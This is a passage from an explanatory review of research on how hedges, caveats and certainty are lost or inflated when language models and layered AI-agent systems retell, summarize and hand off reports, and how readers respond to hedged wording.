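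In the translation chains, texts produced at a temperature close to 0 lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilized, while those produced at 1 continued to drift. Low temperature can therefore be another cause of a plateau. A model that always picks the most likely wording may soon produce a text that it translates back into itself, and nothing changes after that. The stable text may still be inaccurate. Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at temperature 0 in single rewrites, so a low temperature might stop a chain from drifting while preserving a claim that was inflated early on.

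The intended audience can matter more than the number of retellings. In one of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, posts that expressed anxiety about a new job still read as anxious in 96% of chains after 100 retellings for other AI agents. When the model then rewrote them for a human reader, only 27% still read as anxious, and most of the rest had become hopeful. The same change of audience had made no difference to the facts in the library story. These results concern emotion, but they suggest that a claim could still change after surviving many retellings.

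None of these chains included an instruction to preserve the source's level of certainty. Such an instruction reduced distortion in single rewrites, and the translation results suggest that strict instructions also help over many steps. It is unknown how many steps a hedge would last with such an instruction.

### Have people done the same task?

Belem and colleagues say that earlier research on science communication does not isolate chains in which people repeat one fixed rewriting task. They propose an experiment in which some people would have to preserve only the meaning and others both the meaning and the certainty. For now, the experiment by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues is the nearest human equivalent to the model chains.

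| | Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Ghafouri and Ferrara | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who retold the text | Online workers | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Five models |
| Task | Summarize the most important information | Share the important parts | Paraphrase |
| Steps | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Length | About half at each step | No limit | No limit |
| Direct-summary control | Yes | No | No |
| What they measured about hedges | Nothing | Two phrases, and assertiveness in another text | Change in certainty from the original |

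The human workers, whose instructions were quite similar to Gemini's, had to convey the most important information as if they were telling another person about it. Some specific details outlasted claims in both experiments, but the results are less alike than that suggests. The conclusion that people lost from the medical abstracts was the main point. In the library story, the place and the sum of money that survived were a large part of the main point, and the claims that disappeared were comments by officials.

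Comparing people and models directly wouldn't require much new data. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published theirs, so researchers could give models the same 16 abstracts, instructions and length limits, then match each hedge in the human and model summaries to the claim it qualifies, as Du and colleagues did with clinical notes. The direct summaries would show whether people and models differ in a single step, and the chains would show whether one of them loses more hedges with each further step.

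## Reports passed between AI agents and up to a person

In the chains described so far, each intermediary received one text and passed on one text. AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web search over many steps, often report in layers instead. Workers investigate parts of a question and write short reports, a coordinator merges them, and a person reads the digest. Experiments on handoffs show that agents lose both knowledge and signs of doubt, but none of these experiments tracks individual hedges from a worker's report to the digest.

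### How a layered system reports

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the work and starts subagents, typically three to five, each with its own task and output format. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent merges these, orders more research if necessary, and writes a report. Another agent then adds citations, and the user gets the report.

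This arrangement saves space in the lead agent's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. If a subagent used 30,000 tokens and returned 1,500, its summary would be a twentieth as long as the text it processed, though much of what it left out would be dead ends and irrelevant pages.

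The layered system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic had a model grade research reports on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Expressed certainty wasn't a separate criterion, so omitting a "may" would lower the grade only if the grader compared claims with sources very strictly. Both documents are from 2025 and describe one company's products, so current systems may work differently.

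In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) treat a coordinator with specialized workers as one of four typical designs. They note that the workers generally can't see the whole task. This makes it hard for a worker to choose which caveats to report. A worker asked only whether a drug lowers blood pressure might reasonably leave out that the trial excluded pregnant women. The coordinator may know that the reader treats pregnant women, but it won't know about the exclusion.

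### One word for every 64

Suppose 64 workers each write a 500-word report. Eight coordinators each merge eight of these into one 500-word report, and a top coordinator merges the eight results into a 500-word digest. The workers write 32,000 words and the reader gets 500, or one word for every 64. A single report passed along a chain and rewritten twice doesn't have to get any shorter.

| | Chain | Two layers of merging |
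|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 1 | 64 |
| Words in the original reports | 500 | 32,000 |
| Rewritings before the reader | 2 | 2 |
| Words the reader gets | 500 | 500 |
| Average space per original report | 500 words | About 8 words |

An eight-word summary such as "The pill may help people fall asleep faster" has room for the hedge, but not for the dose, the 84 adults or the dropouts. A real coordinator would probably leave out most of the reports and give a few of them several sentences each, rather than divide the space equally.

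Even a perfect digest would therefore lose nearly all of the workers' hedges, because it would leave out nearly all of their claims. As with Du and colleagues' diagnoses, the more useful figure is how many of the remaining claims kept their hedges.

A coordinator could also make a digest sound more certain by choosing which findings to include, even if it copied each one exactly. Suppose half of the workers' findings are hedged, the digest has room for eight, and the coordinator is three times as likely to pick a confident finding as a hedged one. About six of the eight would then be confident. The three-to-one preference is invented, but a coordinator that looks for the most important findings could easily favor confident ones.

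Each added layer multiplies the compression but adds only one rewriting. A third layer of the same kind would cover 512 reports, and the reader would get one word in 512 after three rewritings. Having so few rewritings does little to protect hedges, since much of the change in certainty in the retelling experiments came in the first step.

Merging has one advantage over a chain. The coordinator sees reports from several workers, while someone late in a chain has only one version to work from. If one worker finds a trial and another finds that the journal retracted it, the coordinator can connect the two findings.

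### Confidence laundering

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that agents can turn doubt into apparent confidence without anyone exaggerating. An agent makes an uncertain choice and passes on a clean result, such as a search query, a completed form field or an answer. The next agent trusts this well-formed result more than it should. They call this confidence laundering, and it resembles the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described in organizations.

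They express the problem as a function that maps different states of belief to the same output:

> Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), although π₁ ≠ π₂

Here π is an agent's probability distribution over possible outputs, and Φ is the step that selects one of them. In the paper's example, one agent gives three search queries probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, while another gives them 36%, 34% and 30%. Both send the first query. A recipient that sees only the query can't tell a confident choice from a near tie.

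Another of their examples is closer to a report. A user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Nothing in that message indicates to the next agent that the question was ambiguous.

The argument is convincing for outputs in which an agent can't express doubt. When an agent sends a query to a search engine, it can't usefully add that it nearly chose a different one. In a written report, though, the agent could mention both composers, so the format doesn't explain why it would leave one out. The recipient may also be able to check the original search results, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

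Shi and colleagues think a score or a verbal explanation can convey some of the uncertainty, but that both discard too much. They propose also sending part of the first model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, and a person reading a digest couldn't interpret those numbers.

### The experiments behind the argument

Shi and colleagues ran small experiments with Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Twenty times per question, the model wrote a search query, received web results and answered. The researchers labeled a question as uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. They then tested how well a predictor could recover that label from what the model passed on.

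AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen certain one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gets 1.

| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a verbal description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
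| The answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In a separate analysis of 600 questions, the researchers classed 79% as highly uncertain. If the questions in the table had a similar mix, a predictor that called every question uncertain would have been about as accurate as one that received the verbal description. AUROC isn't inflated by an uneven mix, and it was still clearly higher when the answer came with a description.

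That is modest evidence that words of doubt add information to a bare answer. But the paper doesn't explain how the researchers produced the scores or the descriptions, so better ones might have narrowed the gap with the internal state. The test also shows only that a predictor could detect uncertainty, not that the next agent would have trusted the answer too much without an uncertainty signal. Shi and colleagues do report that such a signal reduced overconfidence in every model they compared, but they don't describe how they measured overconfidence.

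### What a coordinator needs from its workers

Passing on an accurate level of confidence may not be enough. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. A coordinator that receives only those two estimates learns nothing about whether the connectors match, but it could tell if the agents reported the connector types instead.

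In a harder version of the test, the product also had to meet capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of three models, compared with 60 of 60 when the final agent received the specifications. Under the task's rules, only 18 of the 64 possible combinations were compatible, so always answering "no" would have done about as well as combining the probabilities.

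Two workers could therefore hedge correctly, and the coordinator could copy both hedges exactly, but the reader would learn only that the connectors "may" match. The digest would be faithful to the reports but much less informative than it could have been. A coordinator needs a worker's findings as well as its level of confidence.

It also needs to know where the finding came from. Suppose eight workers read the same news story and each concludes that a claim is 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the coordinator started from even odds and treated these as eight independent pieces of evidence, it would multiply them and get odds of 65,536 to 1. Chu and Shen use a standard correction for evidence that all the agents share. In terms of odds, it is:

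> joint odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ) / (odds from the shared evidence)ⁿ⁻¹

In the example, the correction divides 4⁸ by 4⁷, which gives the original odds of 4 to 1. This works only if each agent's remaining evidence is independent, given the true answer and the shared evidence. The coordinator would make the same mistake in words if it turned eight reports that something is "probably" true into "eight agents confirmed". It could avoid this if each report named its sources. Reid and colleagues add that agents built on the same model can make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weak evidence even when they used different sources.

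Letting the coordinator ask questions can help. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no decisions and another knew which entry was needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked for the entry first, but only 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. Asking first no longer made a difference when a more compact format let the whole table fit.

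Asking questions helps only if the agents do it properly. Gemma, a small model from Google, left out the request in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with questions than without them. In the system Anthropic described, the lead agent also had to wait for a group of subagents to finish before it could respond, although it could then start new ones.

Teams of agents often fail to share what they know. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a test of 15 models in which groups with the facts divided among them got 30.1% of answers right, while a single agent with all the facts got 80.7%. Human groups have a similar problem. In experiments going back to 1985, they spent more time discussing what everyone already knew than what only one member knew. A coordinator can likewise miss a caveat that only one worker reported.

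### Eight lives and a 300-character note

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge agents lose when they hand over unfinished work. The experiment used 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, a player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The player has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, and that one of the buttons starts a timer that ends the game unless the player acts in time.

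Each attempt at a world is called a life and earns between 0 and 5 marks, with 5 for reaching the goal. The layout changes between lives but the rules don't, so a good note has to give the rules, not a sequence of moves. The designer explained each world in a note of at most 300 characters. One model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with that note and 0.6% without it, so the important knowledge fits into 300 characters.

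Liu compared four ways of getting through eight lives.

| Condition | What the player receives | What the writer of each note sees |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Everything it has seen and done so far | No note |
| Full record | The screens and actions from all earlier lives | No note |
| Notes from the record | A 300-character note | The previous note and the record of every life so far |
| Notes from notes | A 300-character note | The previous note and the writer's own life |

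In every condition except the first, a new agent plays each life. The next table compares average marks over the last four lives for a single agent and for a chain that writes notes from notes. The share lost is the gap between the single agent and the chain, divided by what the single agent gained over a player with no information.

| Model | No information | Notes from notes | Single agent | Share lost |
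|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |

Between 19% and 48% of what the models gained from their history was lost in the notes. For four of the models, the chain in its eighth life did about as well as a single agent in its fourth. For the other two, it did about as well as a single agent in its third life or earlier. The notes slowed the chains' learning but didn't stop it.

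The loss was larger in harder worlds. Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in worlds that a single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 marks in worlds that the agent solved after the fourth life or not at all. The writer can simply state the rules when one life is enough to find them.

### Where the knowledge gets lost

Liu ran all four conditions with three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where it had lost the most. The differences between conditions split the loss into three parts, shown here in marks.

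| Model | Writing notes from notes | Compressing the record once | Changing the agent | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

Giving the writer the full record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol, even though the notes did not get longer. For Terra, the weakest of the three, it recovered only 40%, and compressing the record once caused slightly more loss than writing notes from notes. Changing the agent made little difference, and Astra did better when a new agent read the record than when the same agent kept playing.

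The 70% and 82% are probably a little too high because they come from the worlds with the largest losses. The original chain was more likely to have been unlucky in those worlds, so a second attempt would tend to go better anyway. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol lost, or 61%.

Changing the instructions helped much less. These are Sol's scores on its ten worst worlds, with notes written from notes:

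| Request to the writer | Character limit | Score | Score with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the previous note | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Keep the same ledger | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what was verified and record what remains unexplained | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |

Longer notes helped. The plain request scored 3.83 at 1,500 characters and 1.65 at 300. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for observations whose importance the writer doesn't yet understand. A ledger can't include a rule that no one has worked out, and its headings take some of the space.

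People may lose less information than AI agents when they pass on what they have learned. Liu describes an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people learned unfamiliar video games. Each person played two lives and left a message for the next, and the chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But the two experiments don't show that people write better notes, because Liu's worlds changed between lives and were often too hard to work out in a single life. Having people play Liu's worlds would allow a direct comparison.

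### Did the notes mark their guesses?

Liu doesn't report whether the notes distinguished guesses from established rules. One model checked which of a world's facts each note stated correctly, stated wrongly or left out. Another sorted the claims in the notes into true rules, false claims and records of a single game. Neither model had a category for claims the writer marked as uncertain.

In Sol's ten worst worlds, 16% of the text in the later notes stated true rules, 18% made false claims and 65% recorded events from a single game. In ten worlds without a loss, the figures were 44%, 8% and 48%. If a note wrongly said that pressing the left button "may" end the game, the coding could count it as a false claim, just as if the writer had been certain, so we can't tell how many of the false claims were stated as guesses.

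When Sol's notes stated a fact wrongly, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. A hedge might have prompted the next player to test the claim, but the study doesn't show whether it did. Asking writers to mark what they had verified didn't raise the score, but Liu doesn't report whether they followed the instruction or whether later notes kept the marks.

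The experiment measures lost knowledge rather than lost hedges. It is also a poor guide to how useful a hedge is to a reader, because a player can test a doubtful rule by pressing the button, while someone with only a digest usually has no such test.

### When an agent summarizes its own work

An agent can lose information in a similar way without passing a report to anyone. In compaction, a model summarizes a conversation that has almost filled its context window, then continues from the summary. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this, it keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, along with the five files it used most recently. A long task may need several compactions, with each summary building on the last, as in Liu's notes from notes.

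Anthropic warns that heavy compaction can remove details whose importance becomes clear only later, as is often true of caveats. The dropouts in the sleeping pill trial may seem minor until someone asks about side effects, and by then the summary may no longer mention them. Anthropic advises developers to write a compaction prompt that captures everything relevant first, and to cut unnecessary material afterward.

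Another method is to delete the results of old searches and other tool calls. Anthropic considers this one of the safest kinds of compaction and asks why an agent would need to see a raw result again. Liu's experiment suggests that it might need to because the result may contain something the agent didn't recognize as important the first time. Saving the results elsewhere before deleting them would avoid most of this problem.

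Liu describes several other studies from 2026 on what agents lose when their context is compressed. *Lost in Compaction* tests whether summaries keep instructions meant to apply for the rest of a session. Losing such an instruction is fairly similar to losing a caveat, since both restrict how to use everything that follows. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* counts the extra steps an agent takes to recover lost information.

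In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki interrupt coding agents and have other agents take over. Notes from the first agent reduce the second agent's work but have less effect on how many tasks it solves. An evaluation that counted only solved tasks could therefore miss much of what was lost in the handoff. As Liu describes them, none of these studies tracks how much certainty the original text expressed.

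### Writing the digest from the original reports

Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. In the example with 64 workers, this could mean removing the middle layer and having the top coordinator read all 64 reports. They could fit in its context window, since at 1,500 tokens each they would total 96,000 tokens. Willison, in *Subagents*, puts the largest context windows at about a million tokens and notes that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000.

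The reader would still get one word in 64, but each claim would go through one merge instead of two. The coordinator could also notice patterns that would be lost in the middle layer. Suppose six workers each mention a single case of liver damage in a different trial. A middle coordinator merging eight reports might leave out a single case as too minor, but the six cases together could be the most important finding in the digest.

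Reading everything also has problems. Chu and Shen gave a Qwen model a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until they allowed it more reasoning. The workers' raw searches would still be too long to read in full, at 30,000 tokens each and 1.9 million in total.

Anthropic suggests a compromise in which subagents save their work as files and send the coordinator a short reference to each. This is meant to limit the "game of telephone", mainly for structured material such as code, reports and charts. The coordinator could then reopen the original file for each claim it intends to include, so a digest with eight findings might need only about eight checks. Checking the originals seems likely to preserve hedges better than summarizing a summary, but neither Anthropic nor Liu tested that.

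### When a person acts on the digest

Reid and colleagues give an invented example of how such a report could go wrong. After a power cut, one agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but can't yet handle a full load. A second agent concludes that the problem is over and tells the public to use power normally. Demand surges and causes a worse blackout. The first agent left out the caveat that would have prevented the mistake, so the second had no hedge or caveat to drop.

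The example is plausible, but neither it nor the experiments can show how often people act on such reports. Shi and colleagues measured a predictor's accuracy, Liu measured scores in games, and Chu and Shen measured answers to artificial problems. None of them gave a person a digest and observed what the person decided.

Real cases should be easier to investigate with agents than with human intermediaries. An investigator would need the workers' reports, the digest and a record of what the person did. An agent system can store the reports and the digest automatically, whereas it took a Senate committee to compare the two versions of the Iraq estimate.

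## What readers conclude when the hedge is gone

Readers respond to hedges and caveats, but mostly in small ways. People apply a finding a little more broadly when it comes without "might" or "suggests", and they trust a number clearly less when a sentence describes it as uncertain. They seem not to notice subtler cues, such as "estimated". Nearly all of this evidence consists of ratings, so we can learn little from it about what people do after reading an overconfident summary.

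### Reading the end of a chain

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested how their chains affected readers. For each type of text, they recruited about 200 people online. Some read the original, and others read a version that the model had retold 100 times and then rewritten for a human.

On four factual questions, readers of the original library story averaged 81% correct, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. But the retold version omitted two of the answers, the number of new jobs and the name of the councilman who objected. Its readers scored 78% and 88% on the two facts it did contain, about as well as the other group. They also seemed to notice that something was missing. Asked whether they had enough information to form an opinion, they averaged 2.9 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.5 for readers of the original. Support for the renovation did not differ significantly between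 the groups.

The version that readers saw is a clear case of certainty inflation. It says the renovation "faces significant risks, including a high probability of schedule delays" and possible overruns of up to 40%. The model had turned the councilman's prediction into a fact, and the 40% overrun on an earlier parks project into a forecast for this one. This is one of 100 final versions, so it doesn't show how often models make such changes. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't ask readers how likely they thought delays were, so we don't know whether anyone believed the claim.

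To measure credibility, the researchers gave each participant two short texts on artificial sweeteners, one heavily hedged and one very assertive. Participants saw either both originals or both retold versions. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Hedged, original | Hedged, retold | Assertive, original | Assertive, retold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
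| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| The level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara worry that readers may trust such text more than it deserves, but the experiment is weak evidence that deleting hedges makes a text more credible. Readers probably preferred ordinary wording to both extreme hedging and extreme certainty. The hedged original calls it "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", which is not how scientists usually write. Its retold version still has hedges. Research "suggests" that sweeteners "may not be as effective as many hope", and their effect on weight loss is inconclusive. The retold assertive text had lost phrases such as "irrefutable fact", and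 its credibility rose by more than the hedged text's did.

The retold hedged text also makes different claims. The original described any meaningful effect on calories as speculative and added that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The retold version states as fact that sweeteners cut calories at first and that people typically make up for this by eating more later. This could be why readers found the retold version more convincing but were slightly less willing to use sweeteners, although the drop in willingness could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

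Readers found the retold texts much less balanced than the originals. The original text about a controversial campus speaker gave four arguments, while the retold version only mentioned a "four-pillar framework". Agreement that the text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Readers of the retold version were also less confident in their own position (4.61 compared with 5.31), although their average support for hosting the speaker was about the same. For a text on data privacy, ratings for presenting multiple perspectives fairly fell from 5.90 to 4.85, and readers felt they understood the issue less well.

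These readers could apparently tell that they had been given less information. They would find it much harder to notice a missing "may", because the sentence still reads as complete without it.

### Who reads a finding most broadly

Peters and colleagues surveyed 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Participants read 18 one-sentence conclusions, each randomly worded as a generic statement ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with "might" or "the study suggests". They rated on 5-point scales how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also ran the survey 50 times each on ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

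On average, readers rated conclusions in the past tense 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points lower. Hedged conclusions seemed slightly less credible than generics (by 0.14 points), while conclusions in the past tense seemed very slightly more credible (by 0.05).

Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the conclusions as applying less widely than laypeople did, and both language models rated them as applying more widely. Peters and colleagues present these gaps as differences in how the groups read generics. But the figures are almost identical to those from their simpler statistical model, which assumes the same gap for every wording, so they are probably averages over the three wordings. The table shows the published gaps and, if they are averages, the gap they imply for each wording, in points above or below laypeople.

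| Group | Published gap | Generic | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.59 | −0.27 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.37 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.18 | +0.38 | +0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.43 | +0.71 | +0.45 |

On this reading, psychologists and laypeople understood generics in nearly the same way and differed mainly on the past tense. Psychologists were more inclined to take "the treatment helped" as a statement about the people studied. Going by the published figures, laypeople lowered their ratings by only about a quarter of a point when a claim was in the past tense, and by about the same when it was hedged.

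Peters and Chin-Yee's coding of overgeneralization in model summaries depends heavily on tense, but changing "helped" to "helps" removes a signal that psychologists use more than laypeople do. This affects how much weight to put on the rates they report. Peters and colleagues warn that the past tense may not stop lay readers from overgeneralizing, and they cite an earlier study by Clelland and Haigh in which laypeople judged the past tense and generics to be equally general. Instructing models to write in the past tense may therefore do little to prevent overgeneralization among the public.

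However, the ratings might not measure what readers believe. Someone who answers "all people" may only be describing what the sentence claims, without thinking the finding holds for everyone. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their questions didn't separate readers' beliefs from their interpretations of the sentence.

The models also gave higher credibility ratings than laypeople, by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek. When asked how best to word a statistically significant finding with a medium effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of runs, compared with about 6% of the people who made a choice. Peters and colleagues suggest that models may write so many generics because they overrate their credibility. But DeepSeek usually preferred "the study suggests", as people did. An earlier version of it had often broadened conclusions when summarizing, so a model's stated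 preference may not reliably predict how it writes.

### Stating the uncertainty openly

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group got only a number, another got the number and a range, and a third got the number and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

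| Average rating | Number only | Number and range | Number and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The sentence reduced trust in the number by a full point, while the range had no significant effect. A second experiment found the same for trust in the number, but the sentence no longer reduced trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports similar results from two later studies and advises against turning a measured uncertainty into a general statement such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure". A summarizer that replaces a confidence interval with such a statement keeps a hedge, but it gives readers less information and probably reduces their trust in the number more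 than the interval would.

An uncertain number deserves less trust than an exact one, so the sentence may have lowered trust appropriately. It is less clear that the range had the right effect, since people noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number about as much as before.

Studies of news stories have mostly tested caveats. Jensen (2007), in *Simplifying Science*, asked whether removing limitations from cancer news changes how readers see scientists and journalists. In the experiment he published in 2008, communicating uncertainty increased trust. Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, in *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, tested four news stories on 1,082 people and found that hedged stories left readers significantly less fatalistic. By contrast, Zhang (2016), in *Conflicting Health-Related Scientific Evidence in News Reports*, found that hedging made no difference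 to the credibility of scientists or journalists.

None of these three results suggests that admitting a study's limitations does much harm to its authors' reputation, and *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found no sign that caveats reduce news coverage. Fear of losing credibility therefore seems a poor reason to leave a caveat out of a summary. But the results don't necessarily apply to hedges such as "might", which *The effects of lexical and discourse-based hedging in news stories* treats separately from caveats.

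### Do readers ignore hedges anyway?

Losing hedges does little harm if readers ignore them, and there is some evidence that they do. Van der Bles and colleagues found that readers did not take words such as "estimated" and "about" as signs of uncertainty. In the second experiment, the unemployment figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower, but neither the wording nor the width of the range significantly affected how uncertain the number seemed to readers.

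Readers may also infer a stronger claim than the summary makes. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* describes a general human tendency to infer causation when events occur together. A reader with that tendency could take "is associated with" to mean "causes" even in a faithful summary.

The survey by Peters and colleagues, however, found that "might" and "suggests", the kind of words that summaries lose, made conclusions seem slightly less widely applicable and slightly less credible. According to Peters and colleagues, undergraduates in earlier experiments by DeJesus and colleagues often judged findings introduced with "shows" or "demonstrates" to be at least as conclusive as bare generics, whereas "suggests" tended to weaken them. A model that changes "suggests" to "shows" may therefore make a finding seem more conclusive.

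Longer statements of doubt can change what readers believe about the world as well as how they rate a text. When Corbett and Durfee varied a news story about global warming, readers became less certain of global warming if an outside expert pointed out limitations in the research, and more certain if a paragraph described the broader research. A summary that drops a dissent could therefore leave readers too certain, although dropping the broader context could leave them too doubtful.

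The objection is fairly strong for words like "about" and for lay readers, but weaker for caveats and for specialists, who respond more to careful wording. Even where it holds, it is a better argument for making uncertainty more prominent than for deleting it. Removing "may" takes information away from careful readers and from anyone who later rewrites the summary, even if other readers would have overlooked the word.

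### Can there be too many hedges?

The opposite worry is that readers do notice hedges, but miss the few that matter when a text is full of them. The sweetener experiment gives this some support. The hedged original has about ten expressions of doubt in three sentences, and readers found its level of confidence no more appropriate than that of the boastful text. The retold version had fewer hedges and did better on most ratings.

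People also object to uninformative hedges. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a finding, 64% of the people who made a choice picked "the study suggests" and 12% picked "might". One wrote that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that". The survey told respondents to assume a statistically significant result, so "might" was arguably too weak. A few also doubted "suggests", including one who thought it could imply a smaller effect than the study had found.

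None of this directly shows that hedges make one another harder to notice. A test would need to give readers a text with many hedged claims, one much less certain than the rest, and ask them to pick it out. They might well fail if every claim had the same "may", particularly since van der Bles and colleagues found that even "slightly" and "a lot" made little difference.

Cutting redundant hedges is therefore reasonable, as long as the most informative hedges stay and each uncertain claim keeps at least one. For the sleeping pill, "may have helped, but a third dropped out" is more useful than a sentence with three versions of "possibly".

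### Ratings and decisions

None of these experiments recorded an actual decision, such as choosing a treatment or approving a project. The closest measures are stated intentions and opinions. Retelling did not significantly change readers' willingness to use sweeteners or their support for the library plan or the campus speaker. Peters and colleagues asked people how likely they were to read more about a finding, share it or use it in their thinking, and hedging lowered that rating by only 0.07 points.

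This could mean wording has little influence on what people do, but the participants had nothing at stake, and a short text about sweeteners may not change anyone's diet, whatever its wording. The stakes are higher for a clinician reading a radiology paraphrase like the one that turned possible COPD into a diagnosis. An experiment could give some clinicians the radiologist's wording and others the model's, then record which tests and treatments they chose.
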